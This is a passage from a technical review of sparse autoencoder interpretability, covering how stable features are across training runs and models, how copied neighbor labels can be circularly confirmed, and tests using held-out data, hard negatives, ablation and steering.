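Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that don't recur across training runs mostly respond to rare surface forms and contribute little to the reconstruction. These features also tend to lie in a smaller space that does recur, which different runs divide up differently.

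Suppose one run covers a plane with two features at right angles, and another run covers it with two features turned by 45 degrees from those. Each feature in the second run is an equal mixture of the first run's two features, but it has a cosine of 0.71 with one of them, so the two would match at a threshold of 0.7. With four features in four dimensions, every cosine between the runs could be as low as 0.5, so no feature would count as shared even though both runs cover the same space.

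Many features still recur when the training data also changes. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* compares SAEs trained on different datasets and counts two directions as matching only if their cosine is at least 0.7 and neither has another candidate that close. Between 25% and 57% of the SAE directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the main directions of variation.

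### Crowded features recur more often

Training several dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which features would recur. They trained three SAEs for Pythia-70M and called a feature stable if each of the other two SAEs had a feature whose decoder cosine with it was at least 0.7. About 64% of features were stable when 64 were active per token, and 56% when 128 were. With 256 active, only 3.4% were stable, partly because most of that dictionary's features never fired.

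The best single predictor of a feature's stability across training runs was crowding, the average cosine between the feature and its ten nearest neighbors in its own dictionary. More crowded features recurred more often, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated features to do so because every run would have to include them. Crowding alone predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.816, meaning that a randomly chosen stable feature was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 81.6% of the time. Firing frequency gave 0.610, and guessing would give 0.5. Combining crowding with five other statistics raised the AUROC to 0.869.

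One possible explanation is that a crowded region has so many directions that some match by accident. Lim and colleagues tested this with their random rotation, which leaves crowding unchanged. No match reached their threshold after the rotation, so they labeled the closest matches as stable, keeping the proportion the same as before. Crowding then predicted those labels no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.501.

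Stable features and their matches also fire together, with a median correlation of 0.95 for the most crowded tenth of features and 0.87 for the most isolated tenth. This counts against the idea that crowded features simply match any nearby direction in a shared space. But all the runs used the same data in the same order, which probably made matching easier.

If a labeled feature B recurs across training runs, its label is less likely to describe an accident of one run. A researcher can also test the label on B's matches in other runs, where a label that fits only by chance should score worse. This makes B a better source for a label, but it doesn't show that the label fits an unlabeled neighbor A. In the same dictionaries where crowded features recur reliably, a feature's firing is almost unrelated to its nearest neighbor's. So although crowded features are more trustworthy and have more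 close neighbors, their labels are no more likely to fit those neighbors.

A more informative check is whether the matches of A and B are also neighbors in the other run. If they are, the closeness is probably not an accident of the starting weights. It could still come from a shared topic, as with the features for "they" and for "he" and "she".

### When a match is only partly the same

Pairing features one to one hides cases where one run has a broad feature and another run splits it across several. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, allow for this by spreading each feature's activity over several features in the other dictionary. They measure a feature's activity by its average squared activation and choose the division that best matches features that fire together.

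In a small model trained on children's stories, two features from different training runs both respond to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the method assigned 98.75% of the first feature's activity to the second, but that amount was only 54.76% of the second feature's activity. The second feature therefore seems to cover more than the first, and the first feature's label might leave out nearly half of what the second does. Suvorikova and colleagues caution that even a complete match of this kind doesn't establish that two features have the same meaning.

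Decoder similarity and firing similarity are provably unconstrained by each other, so when features from different runs are matched by decoder cosine, whether they fire on similar inputs has to be checked separately.

How strict that check must be depends on the use. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured how an image model's output changed after removing a feature, and how it changed after instead removing the matching feature found in another run. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed, while none did after Li shuffled the matches.

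Much of this was predictable from what the features add at their own layer. Let c be their decoder cosine, ρ the cosine between their activations and r the ratio of their overall activation sizes. The relative difference between their contributions, measured in squared length, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

If r is 1 and both cosines are 0.9, this comes to 0.38, above the limit of 0.25 that corresponds to half the size. If both cosines are 0.94, it falls to 0.23. Two features can therefore be very similar on each measure separately but differ too much to replace each other. Li also asked whether features that pass this test keep their names across runs, but could not answer because the object annotations on the images covered too few features.

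### From one model to another

Decoder cosine is of little use between models, because their activation vectors usually differ in length, and even when the lengths match, a direction in one model has no fixed meaning in the other. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, instead run the same text through both models and pair each feature with the one in the other model whose activations correlate most with its own. The models need to share a tokenizer so that their activations can be compared token by token.

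Many of the pairs were poor, so Lan and colleagues removed those that responded most strongly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and those that had no word in common among their top five tokens. They also required each feature to have only one partner. In most comparisons, only 10% to 30% of the pairs remained.

They then asked whether the paired features are arranged similarly in the two models. One measure, SVCCA, uses linear transformations to align the two sets of decoder directions. The score was 0.70 for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. Middle layers were generally the most alike. Features about certain subjects also matched well. For 24 emotion features in two Pythia models, the score was 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling the pairs.

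Their other measure bears more directly on neighbors. It checks whether the distance between each pair of features in one model is similar to the distance between their counterparts in the other. For the same Gemma layers, the rank correlation was 0.195. That is far above the random figure of 0.0004, but the ranking of distances in one model accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the ranking in the other. Two features being neighbors in the smaller model is therefore weak evidence that their counterparts are neighbors in the larger one.

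Individual pairs across models are also less certain than pairs within a model. Lan and colleagues used 22,500 tokens for the Gemma comparisons, while Balcells and colleagues used 10 million for GPT-2. In 22,500 tokens, a feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire only two or three times, so its best match could easily be a coincidence. In a comparison of two Llama models, the 7% of pairs that remained after filtering had an average correlation of 0.66. At that correlation, a label has to score above 0.75 on one feature to guarantee even a positive score on its partner.

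Researchers can avoid matching features across models by giving the models the same dictionary. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a method that translates the activations of different language models into a common space and trains one SAE there, so that feature 19604, for instance, responds to cardinal numbers in all of them. On the same input, the sets of 32 active features in any two models had an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.6, which means that about 24 of the 32 were active in both. Researchers can therefore use the same label for the same feature number in a new model, but they still have to test it on that model's own activations.

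## Circular labeling and how to avoid it

Circular labeling means treating the evidence used to produce a label as confirmation of that label. Suppose a researcher labels unit A "legal contracts" because its neighbor B has that label, and a colleague later notices that the two labels match. The match is not evidence that the label fits A, because the labels would match whatever A responds to.

Most real cases are harder to spot, since several steps and several people may separate the label from its supposed confirmation.

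### Using the same examples twice

Suppose features A and B each fire on 20 tokens in a sample of text, and they share five of those tokens, all in one article about a ferry accident. Five shared tokens are a lot for features this rare, so B could easily be A's nearest neighbor. A labeler who reads the passages for each feature will find the ferry article in both lists and may mention ferries in both labels. The high similarity and the matching labels would then both come from one article, and A and B might never fire together in new text.

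Searching for a nearest neighbor makes this worse, because it picks whichever of thousands of candidates happens to overlap most in that sample. The risk is greatest when the similarity and the labels both depend on a few of each unit's strongest examples.

Neuroscientists call this kind of mistake double dipping. In 2009, Kriegeskorte and colleagues described how brain-imaging researchers used a set of scans to find the spots that responded most to a stimulus, then measured the response in the same scans. Noise helps determine which spots are selected, so the measured response is too strong. Kriegeskorte's team found at least one analysis of this kind in 42% of 134 imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008.

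A label can also look too good if the labeler and the scorer are given examples from the same part of a unit's activation range. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that the explainer, using only its strongest activations, labeled as being about buffers that separate or protect things. The feature also fires on "buff" and "Buffy", and a label written from the whole range of activations included these. That broader label scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrower one. If the test had used only the strongest activations, the narrower label would probably have seemed fine.

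### Labelers who know the neighbors' labels

Dashboards often list a feature's neighbors beside its examples. When the examples are unclear, a labeler who can see the neighbors' labels may borrow from them. If this happens for 30% of features, at least 30% will have a label that matches a neighbor's, even if the similarity measure is uninformative.

Agreement between several labelers has a similar weakness. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding features with bad labels. Three language models label each feature, and researchers treat agreement between them as a sign of reliability. But if all three models read the ferry article, all three may mention ferries. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the models may agree because of shared biases, so they also use three scoring metrics and human inspection.

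### Clusters that confirm their own names

A researcher may read a cluster's members, name the cluster, and then check that each member fits the name. The name "astronomical objects and models" would pass this check for the LBV, LTB and LBG features that O'Neill and colleagues found, but it would also fit many other features in the dictionary, which came from astronomy abstracts.

A cluster's name can also change how people interpret an ambiguous feature in it. Suppose a feature fires on "barking orders" and "barked a reply". On its own, it would look like a feature for shouting. But if its cluster is already named "dogs", a labeler might take it for a feature about dogs and count it as further support for the name.

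A fairer check is to leave one feature out of a cluster, name the cluster from the rest, and ask a judge to match the missing feature to one of ten cluster names. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The judge should read passages that were not used to form the clusters.

### Cut-offs chosen by reading labels

Balcells and colleagues needed to decide how strongly two GPT-2 features in adjacent layers must correlate to count as the same feature. They started with a cut-off of 0.5 and showed an experimenter random pairs of features with correlations near the cut-off, along with the labels GPT-3.5 had written. The experimenter judged whether the features in each pair seemed to mean the same thing and raised or lowered the cut-off accordingly. They settled on about 0.95.

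If an experimenter sets the correlation cut-off at 0.95 because features above it have matching labels, it is circular to then cite those matching labels as evidence that correlation tracks meaning. Balcells and colleagues instead use the cut-off to define "the same feature" when counting how many features pass from one layer to the next. They also show how the number of close matches changes with the cut-off, so readers can judge how much the count depends on it.

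Bad labels can still shift such a cut-off. Balcells and colleagues warn that GPT-3.5's labels are often inaccurate. Suppose each label has an independent 80% chance of being correct. Even if every pair of features at some correlation were equivalent, only 64% of pairs would have two correct labels, and the experimenter would reject many of the rest. This would raise the cut-off and make more features seem to disappear between layers. Vague labels would lower the cut-off because they make different features look alike.

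Choosing a similarity measure by reading labels is riskier because there are more options. Balcells and colleagues also read the labels of features linked by each of their four measures, and judged that necessity and sufficiency gave clearer connections than Pearson correlation and Jaccard overlap. This is a sensible way to find a promising measure, but the same connections can't then count as evidence for it.

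This choice can be misleading. Suppose the labels of unrelated features look alike 10% of the time. A researcher tries 20 combinations of measure and cut-off, none of which has anything to do with meaning, and reads 20 new pairs for each. There is a 59% chance that at least one combination will produce five or more matches, a rate of at least 25%. If the researcher then read new pairs for that combination, the expected match rate would be 10%.

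This kind of calibration is harmless if the researcher tests the result on new units, or if the conclusion isn't about whether labels agree. In Anthropic's August 2024 *Circuits Updates*, researchers started with several candidate metrics for how interpretable an SAE's features are, kept three that improved as a standard SAE's loss fell, and used them to compare six SAE designs. That comparison addresses a separate question, but citing the same three metrics as proof that lower loss makes features more interpretable would be circular.

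### Labels that fit every neighbor

A vague label can make a bad transfer look successful because it fits A, B and most of the units around them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires on dogs and cats. "Animal" scores as well as "pet" on recall, the share of the neuron's firings that the label covers. Researchers also measure recall when they show people a neuron's strongest examples and ask whether the label fits.

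Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics by altering correct labels. They made some labels too narrow by removing half of the inputs each one covered, and others too broad by adding inputs. Only five metrics passed both tests: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, Jaccard overlap, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve.

When a unit rarely fires, some metrics barely penalize a label that is too broad. For example, if a unit fires on 100 of a million tokens, these metrics give nearly the same score to a label that covers exactly those tokens and a label that covers them and 100 more.

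| Metric | Exact label | Label twice as broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 0.99995 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| F1 score | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Jaccard overlap | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a label's accuracy on firing tokens and its accuracy on silent tokens. The extra 100 tokens hardly affect it because there are 999,900 silent tokens. If a label predicts only "fires" or "silent", its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy. Detection and fuzzing scores often take one of these forms, so when the silent passages are random, they too can fail to reveal that a label is too broad.

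Even correlation is unreliable if the test passages overrepresent a unit's strongest activations. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation failed their tests when they mixed the unit's most strongly activating examples with random ones, a common way to save money on simulation scoring.

Another way to expose a vague label is to check whether new text that a language model writes from it activates the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports on a feature that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Texts written from that label didn't activate the feature, but texts written from a label about the Dart programming language activated it strongly. "Web development" might well fit many of the feature's neighbors.

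A good label can still fail this test. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' labeling pipeline, found that for many GPT-2 features, none of the text written from the label activated the feature. It noted that the cause could be either the label or the model that wrote the text.

Sometimes no better label is available. Kim and colleagues describe pairs of features that divide a concept arbitrarily, such as two that respond to different sets of mathematical terms with no evident rule. Each seems to have a clear meaning on its own, and "mathematical terms" would score well on both. Only a direct comparison would show that the label can't be used to predict which one fires.

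### How errors spread

Suppose 90% of a collection's original labels are right, and each time someone copies a correct label to a neighbor, it has a 90% chance of being right there too. After one step, 81% of the copied labels are right, after two 73%, and after three 66%:

0.9 × 0.9³ = 0.66

This assumes that errors are independent and never cancel, so a wrong label never happens to suit the next unit.

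In practice, errors come in groups. Suppose 1,000 units take their labels from 100 original ones, of which ten are wrong. If each original label goes to ten units, 100 units get a wrong label. But if one of the mislabeled units is a hub that supplies labels to 200 units, and the other 99 share the rest equally, more than 270 units get a wrong label. The hub's 200 neighbors will all have the same wrong label, so checking whether they agree would not reveal the error.

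Copied labels can also distort later research. Suppose neighbors' labels match 50% of the time when people write them independently. If one label was copied from the other in 30% of the neighboring pairs in a public collection, 65% of all the pairs will match (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5). A researcher who didn't know about the copying would overestimate how often neighbors share a meaning, and might copy more labels as a result.

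Biologists also infer labels from neighbors, often assigning a new gene or protein the function of the known one with the most similar sequence. In 2007, Jones and colleagues estimated that 49% of the similarity-based annotations in one curated gene database were wrong, compared with 13% to 18% of the other annotations. Part of the gap may exist because biologists rely on similarity for the genes they know least about.

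In 2009, Schnoes and colleagues checked 37 well-studied enzyme families in four protein databases. Swiss-Prot, which experts curate by hand, had almost no errors for most families. In the other three, average error rates ranged from 5% to 63%, depending on the broader group of enzymes. In one of these three, the error rate rose between 1993 and 2005.

Gene databases now give each annotation a code that shows whether it is based on experimental evidence or inferred by similarity. Collections of unit labels could likewise record whether someone wrote each label from the unit's own examples or copied it from another unit, and if so, which one.

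Judgments about labels can spread in the same way. In Kim and colleagues' tool, experts sort a small number of features into categories such as "well explained" or "noisy". Classifiers then extend these categories to the rest of a dictionary of 16,384 features, on the assumption that features with similar profiles belong together. Users check the cases where the classifiers disagree, but this won't catch a mistake that all the classifiers make.

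### A procedure for testing copied labels

The following steps keep the evidence for a copied label separate from whatever produced it.

1. Divide the text into three sets. Use one to find neighbors, another to write labels and the third to score them. Whole documents should go into one set or another, along with any near-copies, or passages from the ferry article could end up in all three.
2. Choose the similarity measure and cut-off on a group of pilot units, then leave those units out of the final test.
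3. Have the labeler work from each unit's own passages, without seeing neighbors' labels or cluster names. Anyone who judges whether two labels match shouldn't know which pairs are neighbors.
4. Score the copied label on the new unit alongside the unit's own label, the label of a random unit, and the label of a random unit that fires about equally often.
5. Use a permutation test to check whether neighbors' labels do better than chance.
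6. Test the label on passages where the neighbor fires but the new unit doesn't, and on passages where the reverse is true.
7. If the label fails and someone rewrites it, test the new version on text that nobody has used yet.

Splitting the text leaves few firings of rare units in each set. A unit that fires 100 times in 10 million tokens will have only about 33 firings in each of three equal sets, so the researcher may need to run more text through the model.

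The controls in step 4 show how much of a score comes from the neighbor. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, randomly assigned labels had a median fuzzing score of 0.51, compared with 0.76 for the features' own labels. A neighbor's label that scored 0.60 would be better than a random one but much worse than the feature's own. Matching by firing rate matters because units that fire often tend to have broad labels, which fit other units more easily. The random transformers that Heap and colleagues studied can serve as a further control to check whether a label reflects anything the model has learned.

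Suppose 200 units in the permutation test score an average of 0.70 with their neighbors' labels. The researcher then shuffles the labels among neighbors with similar firing rates and rescores the units, doing this 999 times. If the shuffled averages center on 0.62 and none reaches 0.70, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. The difference of 0.08 is more informative than the p-value, because with enough units even a trivial advantage will be statistically significant.

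The researcher should shuffle the labels among the neighbors, not among the 200 units. Several units may share a neighbor, so their scores rise or fall together depending on its label. Shuffling among the neighbors preserves this dependence, so the test won't count one lucky label as several independent successes.

### Neighbors as hard negatives

A hard negative is a passage on which a neighbor fires but the unit being tested does not. Paulo and colleagues explain that random passages are a weaker test because most features fire on less than 0.1% of the text, so random passages seldom contain the relevant words. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" would separate its passages from random ones almost perfectly, even though it omits that condition.

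In July 2024, EleutherAI replaced the random passages in its detection test with the passages that most strongly activated each feature's ten nearest neighbors by decoder cosine similarity. Balanced accuracy fell from over 80% to about chance, and it rose again as the neighbors became more distant. The labels apparently described the neighborhood well enough but weren't specific enough to distinguish a feature from its neighbors.

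This test was too harsh, because EleutherAI didn't remove passages on which both features fire. A perfect label would correctly predict firing on those passages, but the test would count the prediction as wrong. If both features fired on half of the supposed negatives, a perfect label would have a balanced accuracy of only 75%. Its accuracy would fall to 50%, the level of guessing, only if both features fired on all of them, so imprecise labels probably also lowered the scores.

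*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids the problem by using only passages on which the tested feature is silent. One language model wrote the labels and another scored them, and then the two exchanged roles. These are the average AUROCs for 100 random features in a standard SAE for each of eight models:

| Labeler | Scorer | Random negatives | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
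| Qwen2.5-32B | Mistral-Small-24B | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Guessing would score 0.50, so hard negatives removed between 30% and 40% of the labels' advantage over guessing. The labels could still partly distinguish a feature from its neighbors. But if a feature's own label scores only 0.68, a neighbor's label might score nearly as well even if it is wrong, so comparing the two scores would be a weak test of the transfer.

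The choice of labeler and scorer can also change the score a lot. For the 100 GPT-2 features whose removal did the most damage, the AUROC with random negatives was 0.47 when Qwen wrote the labels and Mistral scored them, and 0.67 when they swapped roles. A researcher who tried only one arrangement could draw a different conclusion from one who tried only the other.

Two tests in the August 2024 *Circuits Updates* avoid written labels. In one, the sort test, a model reads the strongest examples of two features and then decides which feature a new passage would activate. Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly designed it partly because dictionaries contain clusters of closely related features. The test is most useful for label transfer when the two features are close neighbors, but the comparison of SAE designs used random pairs, which should be easier to tell apart.

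In the contrastive test, the model reads two sentences that differ in one concept and predicts which activates the feature. This can show that a feature labeled "flower" fires on a description of one kind of flower but not another. The test doesn't use a hypothetical neighbor, so it can reveal cases that the label covers but the feature misses, even if no other feature in the dictionary fires on them.

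Researchers should test a label copied from feature B to feature A on passages where only A fires and passages where only B fires. If A and B fire equally often and share 80% of their firings, a label that is perfect for B will have a balanced accuracy of about 90% on A in an ordinary test with random negatives. In a test with equal numbers of passages where both fire, only A fires, only B fires and neither fires, the label will be right only when both or neither fire, so its accuracy will be 50%. They should report the four results separately, because averaging them gives the cases where A and B differ more weight than they have in ordinary text.

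Hard negatives can also help the labeler. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), a method for image models, selects images that resemble a neuron's strongest examples but barely activate it. A vision-language model then describes what the strongest examples have and the others lack, which tends to produce more specific labels. The labeling is still blind as long as the labeler sees only the neighbors' passages or images, not their labels. The final test then needs hard negatives that the labeler hasn't seen, or it will be circular too.

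### Using disagreement to find wrong labels

When two units fire almost identically, a mismatch between their labels suggests that at least one label is wrong. Balcells and colleagues report three such pairs, all with correlations above 0.99, including the "pad" feature and its match in the next layer.

| Label in the earlier layer | Label in the next layer | Correlation | What the earlier feature detects |
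|---|---|---|---|
| Padding or cushioning | Objects with flat surfaces | 0.991 | "pad" and "pads" |
| A geographical location, possibly a country or region | The term "ria" | 0.992 | "ria" |
| Names followed by a country or position | The word "aur" | 0.998 | "aur" |

GPT-3.5 labeled a string of letters as a topic in all three cases. The next layer's label gives the correct string for "ria" and "aur", but not for "pad". The full label for "pad" in that layer mentions flat objects for writing, gaming and medical uses, which sounds like notepads, gamepads and medical pads. Copying it to the earlier feature would have given that feature another misleading label.

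Less obvious mismatches are also worth checking. Balcells and colleagues sampled feature pairs to illustrate different levels of correlation, and one pair with a correlation of 0.976 has the labels "proper nouns of people's names" and "the name 'Don' in various contexts". People's names are far more common than "Don", so the two labels can't both be good predictors of features that fire so similarly. A label that is just too broad is harder to notice than one about cushions, because it doesn't contradict the other label.

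A researcher can decide between two such labels by scoring each one on both units, using new passages. If "the word 'aur'" scores higher on both, it should replace the other label. If each label scores higher on its own unit, the units may differ in a way that the correlation barely reflects. If both labels score badly, the researcher should write a new one.

Near-identical units can also be used to estimate how reliable a labeler is. If each label is right with probability p, errors are independent, and two wrong labels never match, then the labels will agree in a fraction p² of the pairs. Agreement in 64% of pairs would imply that about 80% of the labels are right. The estimate will be too high if the labeler tends to make the same mistake on both units, which is likely when they have the same top examples. For the same reason, matching labels are much weaker evidence that both labels are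 right than mismatched labels are that at least one is wrong.

A researcher can't use the same pairs of features both to choose a similarity cut-off and to find wrong labels. Given the labels "padding or cushioning" and "objects with flat surfaces", a researcher choosing a cut-off would conclude that the features differ and that even 0.99 is too low, while one looking for wrong labels would conclude that the features match and a label is wrong. Balcells and colleagues could tell which was right only by going back to the text and finding "pad".

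## Whether neighbors have the same effect on the model

Held-out tests can show that a copied label predicts when a feature fires, but not how the feature affects the model's output. Two features can fire on the same tokens and have different effects. Suppose both fire on "France", but one makes "Paris" more likely and the other makes "French" more likely. The label "mentions of France" fits both, so someone relying on it could switch off the wrong feature and not get the change they wanted.

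### Three ways to measure an effect

Ablation removes a feature's contribution, which changes the model's activation from h to h − zᵢdᵢ. It measures the feature's effect only on inputs where the feature fires, because zᵢ is zero elsewhere. Steering adds the feature's direction at a strength α, giving h + αdᵢ, and works on any input because it bypasses the encoder.

The third method needs only weights. Each possible next token t has an output vector uₜ, and the feature directly raises that token's score by about zᵢ(dᵢ · uₜ). This estimate ignores a normalization step and everything later layers do with the feature's output.

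Two features with close decoder directions can still promote quite different tokens. Suppose the directions have a cosine of 0.9, and the first has a cosine of 0.3 with some token's output vector. The second direction's cosine with that vector can then be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.69, by the same limit that applies to correlations.

The effect of ablating a feature also depends on its encoder. Li copied SAEs for image models, keeping every decoder direction the same but shuffling the encoders among the features, so each feature had a decoder cosine of exactly 1 with its copy. Across 640 pairs, removing the copy never had nearly the same effect on the image model's output as removing the original.

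Comparing what two features add at their own layer works much better. In Li's three main settings, predicting from this comparison whether two features' ablations would match gave the wrong answer for only 23 to 34 of 2,560 pairs. But later layers can magnify a difference. One pair had a relative squared difference of 0.18 at its own layer and 0.45 at the output, and this gap persisted on images Li had not used to find the pair.

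Even a single feature's effect can vary with the prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from one layer of Gemma-2-2B in different contexts and compared how each feature's removal changed the token scores. Of 10,632 features that were linked to facts about cities and countries and had enough data, only 25 met their criterion for changing the scores in a consistent direction. Of 239 features selected for tasks such as copying and translation, three did. A feature that helps with copying may promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so a fixed list of tokens can't describe its effect. If researchers test two neighbors on different prompts, they may therefore mistake a difference between prompts for a difference between features.

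### The right direction on a silent feature

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tests how well decoder cosine predicts a feature's effect in a toy model where the right answer is known. The model compresses 32 artificial concepts into eight dimensions, keeping 22 and dropping the rest. The paper compares a good SAE with a deliberately poor one, each with 128 features. For each concept the model kept, the paper takes the feature with the closest decoder direction and removes it while presenting that concept alone. Ablation specificity is the drop in the concept's own output divided by the average change in the other outputs. The median was about 169 in the good SAE and zero in the poor one.

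Across both SAEs, cosine similarity correlated at 0.657 with the logarithm of ablation specificity, but the sample was only 44 pairs, 22 concepts in each SAE. In 19 pairs, the matched feature never fired for its concept, so the specificity was zero and had no logarithm. The correlation must therefore exclude those pairs or use a substitute value for them. Combining a good SAE with a poor one could also produce part of the correlation.

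A rerun analyzed the two SAEs separately, using only features that fired. The correlation was 0.859 in the good SAE (21 pairs) and 0.471 in the poor one (18 pairs). The paper concludes that cosine is least reliable where an audit is most needed. That may be right, but the usual 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 0.68 to 0.94 for the good SAE and 0.01 to 0.77 for the poor one.

The paper's abstract misstates its most striking figure. It reports that up to 77% of features with a cosine of at least 0.90 were inert, meaning that they never fired when their concept was present. The 77% is actually 17 of all 22 matches in the poor SAE, and only one of those 17 reached 0.90. In the rerun, three of the 18 features with a cosine of at least 0.90 were inert in the poor SAE, as were two of 22 in the good one.

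All five of those inert matches have the same cause. The toy model represents some pairs of concepts by opposite directions, and the SAE learned one feature for each pair, which fires for one concept but not the other. The audit ignores the sign of the cosine when matching, so a feature with a cosine of −0.9997 counts as an almost perfect match for the second concept. Keeping the sign would avoid this mistake. The rerun's only other inert match had a cosine of 0.924 and appeared on a Windows build of the software but not on the Linux one.

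The opposite pairs show that ablation and steering can give completely different results. Ablating one of these features had no effect on the second concept, because the feature was already inactive. But steering the model along the negative of the feature's decoder direction raised that concept's output with a specificity of 143 to 310.

The evidence from a real model is thin. Of 83 concepts in GPT-2, seven had a matching feature with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those seven features never fired on its concept. Eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, had the same nearest feature. If a researcher labeled that feature by its closest concept, the label would depend on which concepts were on the list.

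### Features that directly predict tokens

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses output weights to estimate how many features promote a coherent set of tokens. Liu and Deng took the ten tokens that each decoder direction promotes most and checked whether they had similar spellings and similar vectors in the model. They also checked whether the feature's effect was concentrated on a few tokens. On average across layers, 24.0% of features in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8% in Llama-3.1-8B passed all three tests.

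The figure of about a quarter depends partly on the choice of cut-offs. Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so at most half of that layer's features could pass. Setting the cut-offs at the 25th percentile raises the Gemma figures to about 50%, and setting them at the 75th lowers the figures to 10%. The spelling test also makes it hard for a feature that promotes "big", "large" and "huge" to pass, yet a feature that promotes both "trust" and "distrust" passed.

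The pattern across layers is less sensitive to the cut-offs. In Llama, almost no features in the first layers promote coherent tokens, but more than half do in the last layers. The encoder weights have the opposite pattern, with many early features tuned to particular input tokens. A label written only from inputs is therefore more likely to leave out a simple effect in Llama's late layers, where it could be read from the output weights with very little computation.

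Liu and Deng then tested whether these predictions hold when the model runs. For each of 100 passing features per layer, they took the prompt on which it fired most strongly, removed the feature and measured how much the score of its top token changed. For comparison, they removed a feature that failed all three tests, fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the passing features, depending on the layer, and at most 0.13 for the comparison features. The passing feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs.

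Part of that gap may come from how strongly the features fired. The prompt was the one that activated the passing feature most strongly, while the comparison feature only had to be active on it. The token was also the one the passing feature promotes most, although the passing feature had a larger effect across all possible tokens too.

For the other three-quarters of features, the token list doesn't clearly explain their effect, but they may still do something important. Some influence which earlier tokens the next layer attends to. When Liu and Deng removed features whose weights suggested this role, attention typically changed at least nine times as much as it did for a matched feature. A label about inputs or a list of promoted tokens would not describe this role, so copying either from a neighbor would leave it out.

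### Steering with a feature's neighbors

If neighbors have similar effects, using them together might steer a model better. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested this on three tasks: making a model answer from a supplied text instead of its memory, write more positively, and avoid toxic language. Existing methods score features by how differently they behave on desired and undesired examples, then steer with the k highest-scoring ones.

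The new method starts with the 2k top-ranked features as candidates. It goes down the ranking, and for each "core" feature it adds the candidates with the highest decoder cosine to it, until it has k features in all. It multiplies each neighbor's usual steering strength by its cosine with the most similar core feature. A "neighbor" here is therefore the closest feature among candidates already linked to the task, which may not be the closest in the whole dictionary.

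Adding neighbors improved the average success rate in all 24 combinations of two models, three tasks and four scoring methods. The gains ranged from 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points, with a median of about 1.2. Seventeen of the gains were statistically significant at a lenient threshold of 0.1. In the larger Gemma-3-12B, 11 of 12 results improved.

The researchers also replaced the neighbors with random features from the same pool. On one task in Gemma-2-2B, the real neighbors did better by 2.0 to 6.1 points. This is good evidence that decoder cosine helps to choose features for steering, but it doesn't establish that the neighbors share a meaning. The published examples, for the toxicity task, point the other way:

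| Core feature | Neighbor | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Different perspectives and values in relationships | Women's health issues in the workplace | 0.54 |
| Medical test results | Punctuation marking pauses or changes in tone | 0.44 |
| Different perspectives and values in relationships | Technical errors in programming | 0.44 |
| Strong frustration or anger | Profanity and strong negative emotions | 0.20 |

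The three pairs with the highest cosine similarity have largely unrelated labels, and the pair that clearly shares a subject has a much lower cosine. The labels are automated, so some may be wrong. But a researcher who used cosine to decide which labels to copy would do worst on the closest pairs.

Some of the improvement could come from the direction that neighbors share with the core features. If a neighbor has a cosine of 0.44 with a core feature and the same original strength, the method adds it at 0.44 of that strength. This increases the push along the core direction by 0.44², or 19%, whatever the neighbor's label. At a cosine of 0.20 the increase is 4%, so most of what such a neighbor adds lies in other directions. None of the three alternatives that Liu and colleagues tried strengthens the core features by an equal amount, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

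The same overlap complicates steering with one feature. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly they had to add each feature to make a model refuse 10 percentage points more requests. Features with closer decoder neighbors tended to need less strength, with rank correlations between −0.19 and −0.55 in most of the layers tested in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. They explain this by arguing that pushing along one direction also pushes along its neighbors' directions, in proportion to the cosine similarity. They didn't measure whether the neighbors caused the refusals, but if they are right, some of the effect credited to a steered feature comes from its neighbors.

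### Why removing one unit can change nothing

Suppose features A and B both fire on a token, and each adds 1.5 to the input of a later neuron that switches on above 1. Removing either one leaves 1.5, so the neuron stays on unless both are removed. Ablating each feature separately would therefore make neither seem to matter, although the neuron needs at least one of them.

B can hide A's effect in this way only if B fires on the same token. Removing A from the SAE's output doesn't make B fire in its place, because the SAE doesn't recompute its activations after the removal. Nearest decoder neighbors often don't fire together, so the unit hiding A's effect may be far from A in decoder space.

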